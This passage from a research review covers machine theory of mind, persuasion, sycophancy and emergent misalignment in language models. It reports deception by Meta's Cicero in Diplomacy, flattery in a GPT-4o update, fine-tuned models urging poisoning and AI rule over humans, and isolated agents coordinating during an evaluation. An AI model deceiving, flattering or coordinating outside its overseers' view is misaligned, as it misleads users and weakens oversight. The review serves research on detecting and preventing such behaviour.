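On Hi-ToM, the first round of training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on fourth-order questions from 44% to 66% and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 57% to 68%. The gains were smaller at lower orders, and on first-order questions the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 90% to 85%, a drop of 12 questions out of 240 that could be chance. The researchers interpreted the pattern as progress in handling nested beliefs. The gains alone can't support that interpretation, because Hi-ToM's shortcut also works best at the higher orders. But a model that relied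 entirely on the shortcut would score about 99% on fourth-order questions, and these models still scored much lower on those than on first-order questions, as one would expect of a system that works through the nesting.

The team didn't copy questions from the benchmarks, but some of its training data deliberately imitates their formats and the kinds of reasoning they require, so the results don't strictly test transfer. Even so, on ToMBench, a broad set of 5,720 questions in English and Chinese that was not part of Zhong's audit, the full recipe added only 0.9 to 2.5 points, depending on the model. The gains were much larger on EmoBench, which tests the understanding of emotions, at 10 to 16 points. *ZenGen* has no results for the recipe with single parts removed, so it is impossible to tell how much the scored reasoning or the screening contributed.

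On a broad test such as ToMBench, a developer would have gained more from switching to a newer base model than from this training. Without the training, the newer Qwen3.6, with 27 billion parameters, scored 81.6%, 3.3 points above the older Qwen3, with 32 billion. The full recipe raised the older model's score by 1.4 points. On Hi-ToM, the recipe helped more than changing the base model. It raised the older model's score from 74% to 80%, though some of that gain could come from the shortcut. The newer model scored 77% without the recipe.

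## Systems built or trained for social tasks

A team that trains a model on belief questions still has to find out whether the model tracks beliefs or exploits a pattern in the stories. Engineers can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing the belief tracking into a program and using a language model only for the other steps. They can also reward a model for a social result, such as a successful negotiation, regardless of how it represents beliefs. Most of the evidence on both approaches comes from models released by 2025, ranging from a 2.7-billion-parameter dialogue model to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's closed o3.

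### Working backwards from an action

The usual way to write a belief model by hand is inverse planning. The programmer supplies the probabilities, and Bayes' rule works backwards from actions to beliefs and goals, as it did when Sean walked to the box:

$$P(\text{belief, goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{belief, goal})\,P(\text{belief, goal})$$

Suppose Nora comes into the kitchen and walks to the cabinet. She may want wine and think it is in the cabinet, or she may want an apple and think the apples are in the fridge. Before she moves, we give these explanations probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. If she would walk to the cabinet with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, the products are 0.24 and 0.07, so the probability of the wine explanation rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07) = 0.77. If she then opens the cabinet, which has a probability of 0.9 in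 the first case and 0.2 in the second, it rises to 0.94.

The answer depends on the assumed probabilities. If hungry people wander to the cabinet with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1, the wine explanation has a probability of 0.46 after Nora's walk, so the apple is still the better guess. Her walk also doesn't distinguish the wine explanation from a third, that she wants an apple and thinks the apples are in the cabinet, because both predict the same actions.

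Each model of this kind covers one sort of situation. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, compare such a model to a circuit diagram, which applies the theory of electromagnetism but doesn't contain it. They suggest that a theory of mind is more like a programming language, with words such as "knows" and "wants" that people combine into a new model for each situation. Their language, memo, lets researchers write such models quickly, but a person still has to write each one. The systems below are designed to have a language model do some or all of that work.

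### A graph for every character

*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymbolicToM, which keeps a separate record of what each character believes. In the paper's example, Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves the room, and Bob moves the celery to a box. SymbolicToM stores the true state of the world as a graph of people, objects and places. It keeps separate graphs for Alice's beliefs, Bob's beliefs, and what Bob thinks Alice believes.

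The program processes the story one sentence at a time. When Bob moves the celery, a language model writes the result ("The celery is in the box"), and other software turns this into a new link in the graph of the true world. The program counts every character connected to the new link as a witness, which in practice means everyone in the room. It updates the witnesses' graphs and leaves Alice's unchanged. To answer where Bob thinks Alice will look, it retrieves the graph for Bob's view of Alice, collects the story sentences that produced it, and gives them to a language model with the simpler question "Where is the celery?"

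This raised GPT-3's accuracy on ToMi, the benchmark of stories about moved objects, by 38 points to 92%, without any training. The number of graphs the program needs grows quickly as beliefs are nested more deeply. With five characters, it needs up to 25 for second-order beliefs and 625 for fourth-order ones.

Most of the social reasoning here comes from the rule about witnesses, which Sclar's team wrote. An engineer can therefore predict some of the system's mistakes without running it. For example, it would wrongly count a character who is asleep in the room as a witness. Engineers can't make that kind of prediction about a language model that learned to answer the same questions from text.

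The system also depends on stories with a simple, fixed form. ToMi has only six types of sentence, but even these can be ambiguous. In one story, people agreed with the answer key 80% of the time when someone moved a hat to a box, but only 20% of the time when someone moved an apple to a pantry, because they assumed that the pantry was in the kitchen with the character the question was about. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues added sentences that state where each container is, but text outside a benchmark doesn't come with such additions.

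### Letting the language model write the Bayesian model

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to work on any story. GPT-4o extracts the events and chooses the hidden variables that matter, such as a belief or a goal. It also proposes a few possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities. The system then combines these probabilities arithmetically using Bayes' rule.

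AutoToM starts with a simple model and extends it if the answer is too uncertain. It scores each model by

$$U = -H - 0.02\,n$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answer (0.693 for an even choice between two options, 0 for certainty) and $n$ is the number of hidden variables. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The first model contained only what Kavya saw and believed, and it gave a probability of 0.50 that she thought the roses were fresh. Its score was −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM then added her goal and her action. Since people who want a beautiful bouquet don't arrange damaged roses, the probability rose to 0.97 and the score to −0.195.

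The example shows the method working but also a weakness, because most readers would know the answer from the statement that Kavya wasn't aware of the monkey. The threshold for stopping is also low. With three hidden variables and two possible answers, AutoToM stops once it gives one answer a probability of about 67%.

The table gives its accuracy in per cent on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with AutoToM |
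|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 88.3 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA (videos of a person searching a flat) | 44.0 | 75.5 |
| MuMA-ToM (videos and text with several people) | 63.6 | 81.4 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 72.5 |
| Average | 63.4 | 80.9 |

Models that the researchers specified by hand averaged 82.7%, so automating that step reduced accuracy very little. ToMi and Hi-ToM contain shortcuts, but nobody trained AutoToM on them, so it had less opportunity to learn those shortcuts than a fine-tuned model.

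The scores for individual question types are more mixed. On BigToM questions about what a character will believe or do given what she perceives, AutoToM improved on GPT-4o for false beliefs (from 88.5% to 93.8%) but did worse for true beliefs (from 96.0% to 91.3%). On ToMi questions about where an object really is, GPT-4o made no mistakes, while AutoToM got 7% wrong. Extra components for modeling beliefs can evidently lower accuracy when the character isn't mistaken or the question isn't about a belief.

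AutoToM uses about 11,300 tokens and 30 calls to the language model per question. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, likewise lists heavy computation as the main drawback of this approach. More computation doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues made AutoToM consider every step of every story, it used nearly twice as many tokens and its average accuracy fell to 78.0%. They also report that it sometimes proposes irrelevant explanations, misjudges probabilities when explanations are similar, or leaves out a relevant variable.

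SymbolicToM works only on the kind of story found in ToMi, so it could be compared with AutoToM only on that test. It scored 98.6% with GPT-4o, 10 points more than AutoToM.

### A small model that steers a large one

In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) kept the Bayesian structure fixed and tried to improve the probability estimates. They worked with MMToM-QA, in which a person searches a simulated flat and the system must infer what the person wants or believes. A language model estimates how likely each action would be under each possible goal or belief, and the system picks the one that makes the whole sequence of actions most likely.

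Large models know more about the world, but fine-tuning them is expensive. The team therefore fine-tuned only a small model, on examples from the same household simulator, and used the change in its probabilities to correct a large one:

$$\bar\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(a)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(a)}$$

Suppose the large model gives "walk to the cabinet" a probability of 0.2 and "walk to the fridge" 0.8. Fine-tuning has raised the small model's probability for the cabinet from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowered its probability for the fridge from 0.7 to 0.4. The formula then doubles the large model's probability for the cabinet and multiplies its probability for the fridge by 0.57. After rescaling, the cabinet has a probability of 0.47.

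The system scored 81.3% when an 8-billion-parameter model steered the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The best earlier method scored 76.7%, and people scored 93.0%. The fine-tuned small model scored 75.7% by itself, so adding the larger model gained only 5.6 points.

Steering raised the large model's own score by 12 points, from 69.4%. About two-thirds of that gain came from a single kind of goal question, on which the unsteered model had scored 21%. Guessing would have scored well above that so, as with the FANToM gains, much of the improvement may come from correcting a preference for the wrong answer.

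The system also scored about 80% in five new settings, including a medieval castle and outer space. However, an untuned 70-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher in the new settings than in the flat, which weakens the evidence of transfer.

### What an engineer can inspect

When SymbolicToM gives a wrong answer, an engineer can open Alice's graph and find the sentence that led the system to record the wrong location for the celery. AutoToM produces a list of explanations with their probabilities, which in Kavya's case shows that the bouquet was the deciding evidence. Storing beliefs explicitly also allows more precise tests. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that learns from records of movement and stores beliefs and desires as separate sets of probabilities. Its main test changes one mental state directly and leaves the others unchanged.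 Researchers cannot do this as directly to a language model through its prompt.

The language model inside these systems is still opaque. In AutoToM, GPT-4o determines what happened in the story, which explanations to consider and how likely each action would be. An engineer can see that it estimated a probability of 0.1 but not why, and in the Nora's kitchen example, changing the estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 reversed the conclusion. A robot controller in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) divides the work in the same way. One call to a language model predicts what the human partner would do under each possible goal, and another compares the predictions with what the partner did.

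The structure guarantees less when the model, rather than a program, tracks beliefs. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reduces SymbolicToM to two prompts. The model first writes down who believes what and on what evidence, then answers from its own notes. An engineer can still read the notes, but no program ensures that only characters who witness an event change their beliefs, and the benefit varies from model to model.

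### Cicero's victories

A rule for good negotiation is harder to write than a rule for tracking who saw the celery move. But a developer can often measure whether a negotiation succeeded, and build or train a system to succeed more often.

Cicero, which Meta's researchers presented in *Science* in 2022, combined both approaches. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Promises aren't binding, so players have to judge what the others intend. Cicero predicted everyone's moves from the board and the conversations, and used a planning algorithm to choose its own. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on messages from human games, then wrote messages to fit the plan. Filters removed any that were nonsensical or would have hurt Cicero's position.

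In 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Meta's researchers wanted Cicero to be largely honest with its partners, so they tied its messages to the moves it was planning at the time. It could still break a promise, because its plan could change after it sent the message. Park and colleagues later examined the published games for a survey of AI deception and found a more serious case, in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England in the North Sea and then promised to defend England there.

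Communication may also have contributed less to Cicero's success than the headlines suggested. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a 2024 study, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people. Cicero usually won, but it was poor at persuading and deceiving them, and the researchers concluded that it relied mainly on strategy. Its league score couldn't have revealed this because the score depended on captured territory.

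### Rewarding each remark in a conversation

Sotopia is a simulated environment in which two language models play characters with private goals, such as a buyer and a seller who each want a good price. Another language model then rates how well each character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. It also rates six other things, including the relationship between the characters, what they learned, and whether they kept their secrets. An early training method, SOTOPIA-π, trained a model to imitate a stronger model's conversations and then to learn from its own best-rated ones.

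Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, replaced this second stage with reinforcement learning. A single rating at the end says little about which remarks helped. They therefore had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and give every remark a share $A_t$ between 0 and 1 of the credit for the final rating $G$:

$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

Yu's team calculated the reward for each remark by multiplying the conversation's rating by the remark's share of the credit, so a remark with a share of 0.5 in a conversation rated 8 earned 4. They did this separately for the goal, the relationship and the knowledge gained, then put the three rewards on the same scale and averaged them. They trained a separate reward model to predict this average from the conversation up to that point, and used its predictions as the reward when training Qwen2.5-7B.

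On the 14 hardest scenarios, the goal rating rose from 6.76 after imitation alone to 7.81, but training brought no improvement (6.69) when GPT-4o had to assign credit without seeing how the conversation ended. With GPT-4o as its partner, the small trained model scored 7.17, slightly more than GPT-4o in the same role (6.97). On the full set of scenarios, it scored 8.31, above GPT-4o (8.19) but below Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.42).

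So a team can deliberately raise this social outcome, if GPT-4o's ratings can be trusted. But GPT-4o also wrote the conversations the model imitated and assigned the credit. Human raters gave the final model only 5.89 on the hard scenarios. They rated it 0.48 points above SOTOPIA-π, about half of GPT-4o's margin of 0.97. The combined reward's advantage over rewarding the goal alone was 0.60 points in GPT-4o's ratings but 0.09 in the human ratings.

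Yu and colleagues argue that the model didn't just learn what its judge scores highly, because it also improved with four other language models as judges and with five different partners. This rules out a trick that works only on GPT-4o, but not habits that language models in general rate more highly than people do. The trained model had longer conversations and made longer remarks, which might be one such habit.

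The table includes ratings that the team didn't reward. It shows results on the full set of scenarios, with GPT-4o as judge and the imitation model as partner. For secrets, 0 is the best possible rating.

| Rewarded for | Goal | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 7.80 | −0.09 |
| Goal | 8.11 | −0.06 |
| Relationship | 8.33 | −0.03 |
| Knowledge | 7.76 | −0.03 |
| All three equally | 8.57 | −0.61 |
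| All three, with double weight on the goal | 8.12 | −1.31 |

The version with the best goal rating was much worse at keeping secrets than the imitation model. None of the three rewards had this effect by itself, so a team that tested them separately would not have expected it. Yu's team also checked the model for toxic language and wrong answers to moral questions and found no deterioration, but neither check would detect a leaked secret. Rewarding the relationship alone achieved most of the gain without the leaks. A developer who wanted a discreet negotiator could choose that version or also reward keeping secrets, but would first have to think of measuring leaks.

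### Persuasion by size and by training

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method to compare how model size and training affect persuasion.

In one study, researchers had 24 language models of different sizes write political messages and showed them to nearly 26,000 Americans. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains diminished sharply with size. Most of the advantage seemed to come from writing coherent messages that stayed on topic, and making a model bigger added little once it could do that.

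Post-training had a larger effect in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a 2025 study in which Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with about 77,000 people. Post-training for persuasion increased the effect on people's opinions by up to 51%, and better prompts by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered much less. The successful methods worked largely by filling conversations with information, and where they made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate. This loss of accuracy was an unintended result of rewarding models for changing minds, since false claims helped them do so. Training on user feedback can reward flattery in a similar way.

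In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a game to test whether such a persuader has a good idea of what is in the other person's mind. The persuader knows how each of three proposals affects three things, such as safety and speed of development, and has to get another player to choose proposal A. The other player is missing four of these nine facts and initially prefers C. If they learned all four, they would choose B. They will choose A only after learning two particular facts, so the persuader has to work out which facts to reveal and which to hold back.

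In one version, the persuader can see what the other player knows and values. In another, the persuader has to find out by asking. In the first experiment, the other player was a program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered information, and changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better by its own values. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see the program's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it couldn't. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions.

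The ranking changed when people replaced the program, first playing an assigned role and then deciding by their own values. Now o3 outperformed the human persuaders, although the difference was statistically significant only when o3 could see the other player's knowledge and values. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people through means such as rhetoric, without working out what they know and want.

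That conclusion rests on one model from 2025 and one game. o3's failure with hidden information also doesn't show that it can't represent other people's knowledge, since it used that knowledge well when it had it. It may have had trouble planning to ask. For a developer worried about manipulation, this distinction matters less than the result with real people. A model that fails a demanding test of theory of mind may still be very persuasive, so the developer has to measure persuasion separately.

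## Social traits that developers did not intend

Training a model to persuade people also made its claims less accurate, and rewarding a negotiator for three desirable outcomes at once led it to give away secrets. Researchers noticed both effects because they measured traits they weren't trying to change. Companies that release chat assistants don't always measure such traits, as OpenAI found out in April 2025. Most of the evidence on these side effects comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from open models with up to 70 billion parameters. One set of forecasting experiments includes newer models, but none of the most advanced models of 2026.

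### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, said that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

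OpenAI trains such updates with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which uses several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

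An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the total reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,q + w\,u$$

where $q$ is the main signal's rating of a reply, $u$ is how much users like it, and $w$ is the weight on user approval. A candid reply has $q = 0.8$ and $u = 0.5$, and a flattering one has $q = 0.6$ and $u = 0.9$. If one change raises $w$ from 0 to 0.2, the candid reply still wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change adds another 0.2, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

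OpenAI ran several checks before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |
| Release test for sycophancy | OpenAI didn't have one |

The update's numbers were good, but some testers felt vaguely uneasy about it. The company released it because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

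The user trial was a poor check for this fault. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and usage patterns, and training had just rewarded the model for getting thumbs-up ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering model will do better in such a trial.

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. But nobody had predicted how much this update would increase it. The failure was in testing as much as in forecasting, because a test would have had a good chance of catching the change before release.

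OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. Other changes include more weight on hands-on testing and an early trial for users who want to give feedback.

All of this comes from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment. The company published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and no experiment that removed one change at a time. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check how much the new reward signal contributed. The episode is also weak evidence about theory of mind. A user who writes that their business plan is brilliant has already stated their belief, so a model can agree without having to infer it.

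### Training models to be warm

OpenAI changed several things at once, so it couldn't easily isolate a cause. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher changed only the style of the training examples. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer tone. They instructed GPT-4o to write like the user's closest friend, validate feelings and say "we", while keeping all the facts. These instructions appear in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

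The team used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on these replies: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They then tested the original and warm versions with questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models answered 4% to 35% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the task. Warmth training increased error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

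The researchers also added sentences to the questions, such as a statement that the user felt sad or believed a wrong answer. The table shows how much warmth training increased errors in each case.

| Message | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
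| Question with a wrong belief | 11 |
| Question with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who feels down thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web page about the study, gives a more dangerous example. Most models dismiss the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model might treat it as an interesting possibility.

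The study's abstract reports an increase in errors of 10 to 30 points, well above the average of 7.4 for plain questions, so the larger figures can apply only to some models and kinds of message. Errors rose by 11 points when users stated a wrong belief. Only about 4 of those points are sycophancy, because warm models also made more mistakes when the user expressed no opinion.

Ibrahim's team checked several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average increase in error rate only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. In the most useful check, the team fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations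 in a cold, neutral style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors.

One weakness is that GPT-4o may have changed some facts while making the replies warmer. The team compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6% of the full set could contain altered facts, and the models might have learned inaccuracy from them. However, instructing three of the original models to be warm also tended to increase errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

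Ibrahim and colleagues had expected the result, because research on human conversation suggests that people who want to seem warm avoid contradicting others. They hypothesised that warmth and reluctance to contradict also go together in the text that models learn from. They correctly predicted an unwanted side effect from knowledge of people rather than from measurements of smaller models. However, they predicted only the direction of the change, and a company deciding whether to release a companion app would also need to know its size.

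### Insecure code and hostile advice

A psychologist could connect warmth with sycophancy. The link is much less obvious in emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault changes how a model behaves in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and his colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI reported it in February 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by code with a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws.

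The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also wrote that AI should enslave humans. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested baking him muffins with antifreeze. Such answers made up 20% of its replies to a selection of questions and 5.9% of its replies to a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave them.

The effect depended on the model and the amount of data. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer hostile answers, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that 500 different examples had little effect, while 6,000 had a strong one. A developer who had first tried the training on a small model, or with a small dataset, would have concluded that it was safe.

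In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on good advice did not. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so developers can't rely on a quick look at the data to catch the problem. The team got similar results when they used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers.

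The researchers then mixed good and bad examples while keeping the total at 6,000. Some misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice examples were bad, while for code the figure was 75%. Test scores for misalignment stayed at zero below these levels, so a team gradually reducing the insecure code in its training data might think it had eliminated the misalignment well before it had removed all the insecure code.

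### What experts expected

Betley told Quanta that the result was a "totally accidental finding". His team had been studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. When they asked the model trained on insecure code to rate how well aligned it was, it gave itself 40 out of 100. Curious, they tried an obvious safety test by asking for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. They saw the hostile answers only when they moved on to harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

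Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), an article on a small website, reports that AI experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. This would be direct evidence that people in the field couldn't forecast it, but the report is second-hand, and its importance depends on what the experts had to estimate. They were badly wrong if they had to guess the share of hostile answers and nearly all said zero. But if many gave broad misalignment a 20% chance, their forecasts may have been reasonable even though it occurred.

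Later studies also raise doubts about what there was to predict. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences. By the usual criteria, 54 of their 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned. The paper compares this with a rate of 4.0% from an earlier study that used deliberately misaligned code. If harmless data can produce similar rates, hostile answers may not always come from malicious training data. However, an answer counted as misaligned if another language model scored it below 30 out of 100, so the rate also depends on how that model scores answers.

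*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect is brittle. A few good examples at first seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, much as Wang's team had found with GPT-4o. Most of this apparent repair depended on the length of the replies in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

A single misalignment rate can also hide which behaviours changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of behaviour separately and compares each with the model's behaviour before fine-tuning. Models with similar overall rates sometimes had very different changes in behaviour, and a low overall rate could hide a large shift in one kind. A forecast could therefore predict the overall rate correctly and still miss a sharp rise in, say, deception.

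### Incidents and how often they happen

An incident such as the GPT-4o update proves that a developer missed something, but we can't infer from it how often training goes as planned, because companies rarely publish reports on updates that behaved as expected. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. It withdrew the April update, but some of the others may have had side effects that nobody measured.

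Controlled studies have a known number of trials, but they don't show how often surprises typically occur either. Ibrahim's team suspected that warmth would cause trouble, trained five models to be warm, and found more errors in all five. Researchers who study emergent misalignment likewise choose data that they expect to cause it. To estimate how often ordinary training has unwanted social effects, researchers would have to sample ordinary training runs and check each one for the same list of traits.

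Some unintended behaviour involves several models. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated and coordinated during an evaluation by OpenAI. Testing one agent at a time is unlikely to reveal this kind of behaviour.

### Personas inside the network

Researchers who are more optimistic about forecasting reply that developers were surprised because they looked only at the model's answers. If the cause of a broad change is visible inside the network, a suitable tool might detect it early.

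Wang and colleagues looked for such a cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activity inside a model as a sum of a few components from a collection of, in their case, 2.1 million. Each component, or feature, tends to be active on a particular kind of text. The team compared the activity of GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most. They then steered the model with each one, as Kouwenhoven's team did with the "think" vector for false-belief stories.

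The feature with the strongest effect was active mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced hostile answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining because its training text is full of them. Fine-tuning on bad advice can then reduce the loss by making a malicious character more active, since such a character would give bad advice. The same character would also behave badly in other situations, which would explain why the effects of the fine-tuning extend beyond bad advice.

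In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. The team then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports the idea that the personas come from pretraining. In contrast, *An Emergent Mirage* reports only limited evidence that emergent misalignment leaves a stable trace inside the network.

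The toxic-persona feature also gave an early warning, becoming substantially more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model's answers still showed no misalignment. However, Wang's team measured the feature after fine-tuning, so it offers a more sensitive way to inspect a finished model than testing its answers, but does not predict the result of training.

A persona vector is a simpler instrument that needs no sparse autoencoder. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can obtain one automatically from a description of a trait in ordinary language. For sycophancy, they would collect a set $A$ of replies that show the trait and a set $B$ of replies that don't, record the network's activity $h$ on each, and subtract the averages:

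$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} h_j$$

They monitor a model for the trait by projecting its current activity onto $v$. A rising value suggests the model is becoming more sycophantic. They can also subtract a multiple of $v$ to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced.

The same calculation could be used to screen data before training. A developer would run the untrained model on each prompt in the dataset, once with the reply from the dataset and once with a reply of its own, and compare the projections:

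$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left(h_i^{\text{data}} - h_i^{\text{own}}\right)\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

A large positive $\Delta$ would mean that the data are more sycophantic than the model, so training on them would probably make the model more sycophantic. Developers could then consider removing individual examples with high values. But the method covers only traits that somebody has thought to describe, and a vector built from flattering replies may also give high values to replies that are merely friendly.

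There is some other evidence that a model's state before fine-tuning helps predict its later behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from it how well aligned the answers to those questions would be afterwards. This helps explain why a misaligned model gives hostile answers to some questions and normal ones to others, but developers can't use it to tell whether a new dataset is dangerous.

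### Forecasts from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether anyone can predict unwanted traits before training. Its benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, each naming a model, a dataset and a failure such as sycophancy or deception. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will significantly increase the failure, and by more than harmless fine-tuning does.

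To find the right answers, the team had to do the training, using 17 models and 32 datasets. They wrote some of the datasets to demonstrate one failure. Others were harmless, and others mixed real training data with up to 50% bad examples. The team measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions. In one question on sycophancy, a user wants to put all his savings into high-risk investments, and one of the four replies praises his instinct.

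Their own forecaster has GPT-5 examine the dataset and report on any harmful patterns. It combines four numbers by logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + w_1\alpha + w_2\gamma + w_3 B + w_4 b$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability and $\alpha$ is how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs. The rating $\gamma$ measures how consistently the data push towards this failure, $B$ is the highest such rating for any failure, and $b$ is how often the model already chooses the bad answer before fine-tuning. The team fitted the weights on the 12 weaker models and tested the forecasts on the five stronger ones, using datasets left out of the fit.

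The table compares the forecasters by AUROC, the measure that Zhou and colleagues used for their predictions, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model itself, before fine-tuning | 0.45 |
| Frontier models that read 100 training examples | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the four numbers in its prompt | 0.79 |
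| Logistic regression on the four numbers | 0.80 |

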